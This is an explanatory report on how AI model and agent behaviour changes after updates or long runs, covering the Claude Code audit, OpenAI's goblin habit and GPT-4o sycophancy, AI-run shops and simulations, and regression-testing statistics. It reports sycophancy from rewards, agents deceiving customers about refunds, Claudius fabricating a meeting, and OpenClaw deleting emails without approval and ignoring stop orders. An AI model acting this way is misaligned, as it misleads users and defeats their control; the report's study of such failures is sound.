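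The main measure is how many files the agent reads per edit. A careful programmer reads related code before changing anything, and an agent that stops doing so will probably break things.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
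| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Most of the decline in reading came in mid-February, when the ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week. This was at least two weeks before the first change that Anthropic later named, so neither the March 4 reduction in effort nor the caching bug can have caused it.

The audit attributes the loss of quality to a different change. Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and benvanik argues that the decline closely matches this rollout. But in the table, 3.8 of the 4.6 points had already been lost by March 8, which contradicts that argument. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the change only hid the reasoning and did not shorten it.

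A better candidate from Cherny's reply is *adaptive thinking*, which Anthropic released with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and which lets the model decide how long to reason about each step. By the audit's estimate, the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. The reasoning was still visible in the logs then, so hiding it cannot explain the drop. Cherny agreed that adaptive thinking would have affected the length but maintained that it usually works better than a fixed allowance. If adaptive thinking was responsible, the behavior changed with the new model, and the customer took about a month to recognize it.

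But the customer also changed how it worked. It ran one to three agent sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The percentages imply that the early period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with 14,900 for March 8 to 23. An agent may need to read more when building something new than when applying many small corrections, so the type of work could explain some of the decline.

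Other figures are weaker evidence. The customer wrote a program that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and forces the agent to keep working. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the earlier zero is not an independent measurement because the customer built the program in response to those incidents and added each phrase after the agent had used it. Claude wrote the audit from the customer's data and interpreted hidden reasoning as missing reasoning.

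The audit's author replied to Cherny that the decline persisted with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off, and accused Anthropic of secretly limiting subscribers. Another participant asked for a test that sent the same prompts once through a subscription and once through the paid API. Without that test, it is clear from the logs that the behavior of this customer's agent changed in February, but not how much of the change came from the model. The case also shows the value of keeping records, because Claude Code deletes old logs after some weeks by default, and most users who felt that something had changed had nothing to compare.

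### A habit that grew from model to model

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the source. When OpenAI looked into users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The words were still uncommon and did no obvious harm, so nobody was alarmed.

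The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but this could not explain why mentions of goblins also increased without that prompt. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same problem, with and without creature words, that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with creature words. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

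OpenAI believes that reused text strengthened the habit. The reward favored playful answers, and some of those contained goblins. The model then produced more such answers, and when developers used its output as training examples for later stages, it learned the habit again. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

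Each of these models behaved the same way from its first day, so no single deployment had a late onset. A fresh copy of GPT-5.1 would mention goblins as often today as it did in November. The behavior grew from one update to the next as training examples accumulated, so restarting or resetting a model cannot remove it. The loop resembles that of an invoice assistant copying errors from its own ledger, except that each cycle takes a full round of training.

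The late diagnosis affected the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured the habit in November 2025 but connected it with the Nerdy personality only after the launch of GPT-5.4, and it retired the personality in mid-March 2026. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data.

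For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction that suppresses references to goblins, and published a command for users who want them back. The habit remains in the model's weights, so the references will return if an engineer deletes that line while tidying the prompt. Similarly, Claude began dropping tokens again when engineers removed the December 2024 workaround.

OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, but it is based mostly on retrospective comparisons. The company does not report training a second model without the suspect reward, which would show how much of the increase that reward caused.

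### A fault that appeared at once: GPT-4o in April 2025

In the best-known bad update of recent years, the behavior changed as soon as the update was released. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it was too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

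OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of the model did well on the prepared evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of a small number of users who received the new version with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

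The A/B test missed the model's sycophancy because it judged the model by whether users approved of its answers. Testing with ten times as many users, or for ten more weeks, might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A longer trial helps when a fault takes time to appear, but delay didn't cause this failure, and the test needed to measure something other than approval.

As with the goblins, a reward had an unintended effect. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw that a user's stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

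The new behavior was detected about three days after the release began. The delay from first exposure was longer, because participants in the A/B test had encountered the behavior earlier, on a date OpenAI does not give. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users still noticed the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversation and did not depend on an idle session, a rare supplier or a long history.

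### The four dates side by side

Several companies say when they repaired a problem but not when they first understood its cause. For those incidents, the table gives the repair date as the latest possible date of diagnosis.

| Fault | Change | First wrong behavior | First reports | Cause known | What came late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: routing error | August 5, 2025 | Same day | Early August | By September 4 | Detection |
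| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | Same day | By August 30 | By September 2 | Detection, by a few days |
| Claude: compiler fault | August 26, 2025; defect present by December 2024 | August 26 | Not given separately | By September 12 | Onset, if counted from December; also detection |
| Codex: more compaction | No single date | Unknown | About September 15, 2025 | October 31, in part | Probably onset |
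| Claude Code: lower effort | March 4, 2026 | Same day | Soon after | From the start; reversed April 7 | The decision to reverse it |
| Claude Code: caching bug | March 26, 2026 | After a session's first idle hour | Not given separately | By April 10 | Onset within a session; detection overall |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | Same day | Not given separately | By April 20 | Detection, by a few days |
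| GPT-5 series: goblins | GPT-5.1, November 2025, or earlier | At launch or earlier | November 2025 | About March 2026 | Diagnosis, while the habit grew |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | Same day; earlier in the A/B test | By April 27 | May 2, provisionally | Neither, by much |

Most of these faults affected behavior on the day the change was made. The compiler fault and the caching bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the compaction problem probably grew as people changed how they used Codex. None involved an agent's own notes gradually degrading over weeks, as they do in the memory experiments. A provider would have difficulty finding such a fault because it would be in a customer's memory store, and the few customers affected would each see something different.

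## What agents did when left to run for weeks

Gradual damage inside one customer's agent is most likely to appear in the accounts of people who left an agent running and watched it. Several operators have published such accounts, mostly of agents in charge of small businesses, and they describe plenty of strange behavior that began after days or weeks of normal work. To show that an update had a delayed effect, a case has to answer three questions:

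1. Did anyone update the agent before its behavior changed?
2. Did its stored state (its memory store or its conversation so far) cause the change?
3. Would a fresh agent, the same model with nothing stored, have done the same?

### An office shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because its context window could not have held the shop's full history. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

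On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. In that meeting, it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and returned to normal work on April 1.

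Anthropic mentions no update before the episode and does not know what triggered it or how the agent recovered. Stored notes are an obvious possible cause, but the one note known to be false coincided with the recovery. Nobody started a second Claudius with empty notes that morning to see whether it would behave the same way.

A smaller lapse more closely resembles the memory failures in the experiments. An employee asked why the shop gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then began offering them again within days. It may not have recorded the decision in its notes, may not have looked it up, or may have seen it and given in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too willing to grant requests, a tendency that would affect a newly started agent just as much.

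Newer models ran the shop in the second phase, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop had lost money in the first phase but became profitable in the second, with few losing weeks, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Anthropic's second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), lists many other changes from the same period. Claudius received customer-tracking software, a better web search and a display of what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Two more agents joined, a merchandise designer and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

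W, H and E in the formula for behavior all changed, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from the new models. Even the effect of a single change was hard to judge. After Seymour Cash was introduced, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases. Comparing the setups this way can keep the customers roughly constant, but the model and the harness still change together.

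Another problem in the second phase appeared only in long conversations. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this with a "spiritual bliss" pattern it had already described in the Claude 4 models, so the behavior probably didn't require months of shop records. Firmer prompts eventually stopped it.

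### The same job in simulation

The shop grew out of a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find products, order them from suppliers by email, stock the machine and set prices. At each step the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of memory store. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

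Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model, each starting with the same money, the same instructions and an empty memory. Results still varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods but made money in only three runs. Those three must have averaged nearly $3,400, while the worst run ended at $476.

Most failures began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. When it tried to stock the vending machine, it failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but some agents treated it as a disaster. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent started describing its tool calls in words instead of making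 them, and did so for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up noticed the date on a delivery email more than 800 messages later and resumed selling.

These failures required no model update or long history. The conditions for them existed from the first order, so the fault is dormant. Newly started agents failed in some runs but not in others.

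It is harder to say whether a full context window contributed. The table compares the average day sales stopped with the average day the agent's history reached 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
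| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the last two columns (1 is a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 is none). Their abstract therefore suggests that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. But nine averages are too few to support this. Gemini 2.0 Pro is an outlier, and its average and worst results are identical, as if they came from a single run. Without it, the correlation is 0.81.

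The higher figure does not show that a full window causes failure either. A model that sends few messages per simulated day takes more days to fill its window, and it also has more days to sell before it reaches the 2,000-message limit. Only comparing individual runs could separate these effects.

There is better evidence against one version of the memory explanation, that models fail because their input keeps getting longer. The input stops growing once the context window is full, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with smaller ones. Forgetting could well cause trouble weeks later, though, because every new message pushes out an old one once the window is full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary in its notes but never read one back.

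Newer models have been tested on the current version of the benchmark, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In a competitive version with three rival machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These agents can run a business for a simulated year and make money, but Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in that time.

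In a chart from an Andon Labs talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 only late in the simulated year, so a shorter test would have ranked the two the other way around. *AutoVend* (2026) tracks performance over time rather than only the final balance, because it is hard to tell from a total why an agent succeeded or failed.

Newer models do not always behave better. Claude Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then did not pay it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 behaved deceptively, that Opus 4.8 was an improvement, and that Fable 5 moved back toward the earlier models' behavior. An operator who replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 might not notice the change until a customer asked for a refund.

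### An inbox too large for the agent

In 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without asking.

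Yue, quoted by Willison, explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary lost her instruction. A later experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this, since their agents deleted emails without approval only after compaction. Those agents were all new to the task, so a fresh OpenClaw might have done the same with Yue's real inbox, and the fault was probably dormant. The weeks with the small inbox gave Yue confidence but did not test how the agent would handle a large one.

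The lost instruction does not explain why the agent continued after Yue sent several orders to stop between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. The earlier compaction cannot have removed those orders, because she had not yet sent them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that Yue had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. If she had, that stored instruction also contributed, and a copy of OpenClaw without those files might have waited for approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is based on her account.

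### A store, a café and four radio stations

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how that machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself and that someone had to remind it.

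That looks like memory loss after about four months, though Luna may have failed to retrieve a policy that was still in the store. A fresh Luna would not have known the policy either, so its failure to apply the rule would not have been evidence about aging.

Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. In less than a month it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took in $5,700. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, saying that Mona forgets old orders once they leave it.

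This could explain repeated orders, but not the tomatoes, which were a mistake the first time. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders within two weeks of opening. Both agents may have been bad at judging quantities from the start. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that months later, in November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. This doesn't show that Mona has gotten worse, because a café can lack customers for many reasons.

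Andon Labs gave four models the same prompt and $20 each, and each ran a radio station for about six months. After 96 hours, the Gemini station began pairing historical disasters with ironic songs, such as a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with Pitbull's "Timber". Later it began using corporate jargon. The phrase "Stay in the manifest" appeared in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. The Grok station repeated one weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days. The GPT station remained steady throughout.

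A short test misses this sort of late change. The repetition suggests that the models were copying their own earlier broadcasts. But each model had only one station, so the GPT model may resist such loops or may have been lucky, as some Vending-Bench runs were.

Andon Labs also replaced models during the trial. Claude Haiku 4.5 had turned its station toward political protest and tried to quit on March 4. Opus 4.7 replaced it in April and was apparently more stable. When Grok 4.3 took over the Grok station in May, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any speech, though that speech sounded more natural. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) was published on May 13, so the silence must have begun within days of the switch. The cause could be Grok 4.3 itself or its response to any history it inherited. A second Grok 4.3 station with no history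 would have distinguished these explanations.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies work toward open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and all of them share a chat. Between April and December 2025, nineteen models pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity. They worked two hours each weekday at first and later about four.

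Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, but it spent two weeks convinced that faulty software had trapped it and published a plea for help. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains how the model's memory could have kept the error going. Gemini recorded each apparent bug, and the notes led it to treat the next misclick as another bug. Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern, because the Village had only one copy of each model.

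Other agents in early 2025 also mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person, so Claudius's claim that it would wear a blazer probably did not depend on anything specific to its notes. Both o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, which suggests that OpenAI's models at the time tended to do this. But agents in the Village also influence one another, so behavior they share may not have arisen independently. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, every other agent treated it as real, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

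Later models did better. Gemini 3 Pro kept working in situations where Gemini 2.5 Pro had expressed despair, but the two were separate agents with separate memories, so the model was not the only difference. As a control, the project repeated a gaming contest without the shared chat, and agents stayed with the first game they tried instead of copying one another. In other control trials, one agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole group. Neither comparison varied the age of an agent's memory.

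### How far the cases answer the three questions

| Case | Update before the change? | Stored state the cause? | Would a fresh agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius claims to be human | None reported | Unknown | Untested; similar agents did |
| Claudius's shop becomes profitable | Yes, many at once | Unknown | Untested |
| Vending-Bench agents break down | No | Not necessary; forgetting may contribute | Yes, in some runs |
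| OpenClaw deletes emails | None reported | Probably, through compaction | Probably, given the same inbox |
| Luna forgets its own policy | Unknown | Probably | Not a useful test |
| Mona orders too much | None reported | The operator's guess | Untested; Luna did so early |
| Gemini station repeats a phrase | None reported | Plausible | Untested |
| Grok 4.3 station falls silent | Yes | Unknown | Untested |
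| Gemini 2.5 Pro believes it is trapped | None reported | Plausible | Untested |

Only Vending-Bench and the email case come close to answering all three questions, and the email case does so only with the help of an experiment by other people. Neither case followed an update. In the cases that did, either the behavior changed within days or the operator had altered so much else that nobody could trace the cause. The model swaps in AgingBench damaged agents weeks later through their memory, but none of these cases documents an update doing that. The operators were not looking for such damage, and most had only one agent to observe.

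### What a fresh agent on the same day would add

Anthropic could easily have run a control on April 1, 2025, by starting a second copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the same prompt and tools but empty notes, and sending it the messages that employees were sending to Claudius. If the copy had also claimed to wear a blazer, the cause would have been in the model, the prompt or the messages. If it had answered normally, the notes and the earlier conversation would have been more likely causes. The copy has to run on the same day because the provider's serving software, the news and the customers can all change within a week.

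One run is not enough, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did in Vending-Bench. If fresh agents go wrong 30% of the time, as in the email experiment, a single fresh run will look fine 70% of the time. It takes nine runs to bring the chance that all of them look fine below 5%. The operator also needs to run several copies with the full memory to check that the behavior recurs. If only one in ten copies of Claudius with its notes had mentioned the blazer, a normal answer from a copy without them would have been weak evidence that the notes were the cause.

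When a task depends on stored knowledge, the fresh-copy test, which uses the memory store as it was on the day of the update, is a better control than an empty memory. An invoice assistant with no notes would also pay Marlow Steel in full, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the fault had nothing to do with memory. To find the note responsible, the engineer can then delete or restore one entry at a time, as Cloos and colleagues did with their tower builders.

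After an update, the comparison should also include the old model, with each model run on both the old and the current store. If the new model fails only with the current store, and the old model also fails with it, the damage is in what the agent has written since the update. If the old model works with the current store, the problem is in how the new model reads it.

All this is harder in a real business than in a simulation. Andon Labs had seven vending machines by August 2025 and had used six models, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but machines with different customers are poor controls for one another. Two agents also cannot both order bread for the same café. An operator can give the copy the same messages and log its replies without sending them, but once a reply differs from the live agent's, the customers' next messages respond to something the copy never said.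 The method therefore works best for a single decision or a short exchange. Keeping the test short also makes it affordable for a business like Mona's café, where on many days the tokens already cost as much as the café earns.

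## Regression testing when outputs vary and state grows old

Running a fresh copy of an agent helps explain a failure that has already happened. To catch failures before a release, developers use *regression testing*, in which they rerun a saved set of inputs after every change and compare the results with the expected outputs. If a payroll program computed a tax of $412.50 for a sample employee yesterday and computes $421.50 today, the change broke something. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing language models this way, with a frozen set of important cases, including past failures, that is rerun automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change. The new answers may use different words, but they must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals.

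Classical regression testing assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, so one run per test is enough. It also assumes that every test starts from the same clean state, so earlier work cannot affect the result. Neither assumption holds for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one test can differ in their tool calls as well as their final outputs. Starting from a clean state removes the memory store, where many late faults develop.

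### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming problems. They ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the whole set, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

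A single comparison can therefore make the worse model look better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each agent 52 times on a smaller model and 52 times on a larger one. The larger model was clearly better on average, but by less than one standard deviation of the variation between runs. A team that tried each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. In the main set of 312 runs, ten broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A regression test that checked only the score would have counted them as improvements.

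### How many trials a small drop requires

Suppose the invoice assistant settles 70% of disputed invoices without help, and the vendor wants to know whether a new model would settle only 67%. If each version gets its own independent set of invoices, the number of trials per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The result is

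n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,755

At 30 invoices a day, the wholesaler would need four months to supply that many invoices, and longer to supply that many disputed ones. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials. A test with 200 invoices per version can reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more.

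The vendor cannot reach 3,755 by running 100 invoices 38 times each. Repeated runs measure more precisely how a model does on those 100 invoices, but give little information about others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas that account for this repetition. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software that applies them, notes that the corrected margin of error can be more than three times the usual one.

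Repeating the tests helps if the question is only about a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change on their programming problems typically takes nine complete runs per version, and detecting a one-point change takes 36. With 500 problems, that means 4,500 or 18,000 agent runs for each version.

### Comparing versions task by task

Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Suppose the old and new models each attempt the same 1,000 disputed invoices, with these results:

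| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 270 |

The scores are again 70% and 67%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 90 invoices, out of 1,000, on which the models' results differed. The new model did worse on 60 of these and better on 30. If the models were equally good, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and 60 or more of the 90 would be worse only about once in a thousand times, so the drop is almost certainly real. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of 1,000 invoices, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 7% of the time.

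Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the sample size for paired tests. The expression in square brackets becomes the variance of the difference between the two results on one task, which equals the share of tasks that change minus the square of the drop:

n = 2.80² × (0.09 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 780

About 780 invoices would therefore be enough, instead of 3,755 for each version. The reduction is this large only because I assumed that few results change.

 

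In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required number of tasks by a factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). With three of the five common statistical calculators Kotawala tried, an obvious way of adjusting the result for pairing gives half the correct number of tasks.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) use McNemar's test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have damaged it. One such change lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points. The drop was within the margin of error when they treated the two scores as independent, but clear when they compared the two versions answer by answer. This method can detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

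To save money, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half. This makes sense when the two versions are nearly the same model. Removing tasks is riskier with a new model or an agent with an old memory, because either may fail on tasks that caused no problems before.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023 and its critics

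In mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its launch. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about as good as guessing. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version no longer reasoned step by step when the prompt asked it to. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran correctly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

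*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, argued that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. The first version had tested the models on 500 numbers, all prime. When the critics tried 500 composites, they found that the March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite, so both were mostly guessing. The June model's code often failed only because the model had put formatting marks around it, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code was correct.

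The figures above come from the revised study, which addressed both points. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's code passed 70% of the time in June, up from 52% in March, so its programming had improved on this test. The revision also added 500 composites, and a model that called everything prime would have scored 50% on the new set, compared with GPT-4's 84% in March. But Chen and colleagues drew these composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than nine in ten of which have a factor below 30. The critics had deliberately left out such easy cases. A model that spots small factors and calls everything else prime would do well on Chen's set and badly on the critics' set, so the March score does not prove that GPT-4 could test for primes.

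The critics accept that a change in behavior can break a product even if the model's ability is intact. A good regression test therefore scores each answer twice, once exactly as the next program will receive it and once ignoring the formatting. It also needs questions with different correct answers. If every number in a test is prime, a model that has started guessing "composite" can look like it has lost skill.

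Chen and colleagues also took the precaution of comparing each version with itself. On an opinion survey, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, whereas 27% of answers changed between the versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies have been less careful about this. One of them tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. None of the studies reports how small a change it could have detected.

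### Regression tests built for agents

Running enough tests to detect a small change can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent on a leading model. The proposed framework adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail, and stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the old version of an agent passes 90% of the time, and the vendor worries about a fall to 80%. Each pass is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if nothing has changed, and each failure is 0.2/0.1 = 2 times as likely if the rate has fallen. The vendor keeps a running ratio that starts at 1, multiplying it by 2 after each failure and dividing it by 1.125 after each pass. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, 20 passes in a row would clear the update, and five failures in a row would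 block it.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but every run passed, which is the easiest case for stopping early. No pass rate had fallen, so there was no regression for pass/fail tests to detect. This undermines the paper's claim that pass/fail testing had "0%" power while behavioral "fingerprints", which summarize how an agent acted, had 86%. Fingerprints can show that an agent's behavior has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

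Developers of ordinary software can save time by running only the tests that use the code they changed. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organization's agent, notes that developers can't tell from a change to an agent which test questions it will affect. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in groups of related cases, such as all handwritten invoices, because one case can fail by chance and an overall average can hide a decline in one group.

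*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software for turning recorded failures into tests. The software saves the input and output each time an agent calls a model or a tool. A developer can replay the incident with some steps taken from the record and others running new code. In one example, a trading agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test sends the model's original order to the repaired trading tool and checks that the tool refuses it.

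In all six incidents the researchers tried, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. A test that took every step from the record failed both versions, because the repair never ran. The six agents used simulated models, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the results do not show how many real faults the method would catch. The method suits harness updates best, because the model's replies can come from the record. After the weights change, the model has to run live, so its outputs vary again.

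### Testing with old memories and long sessions

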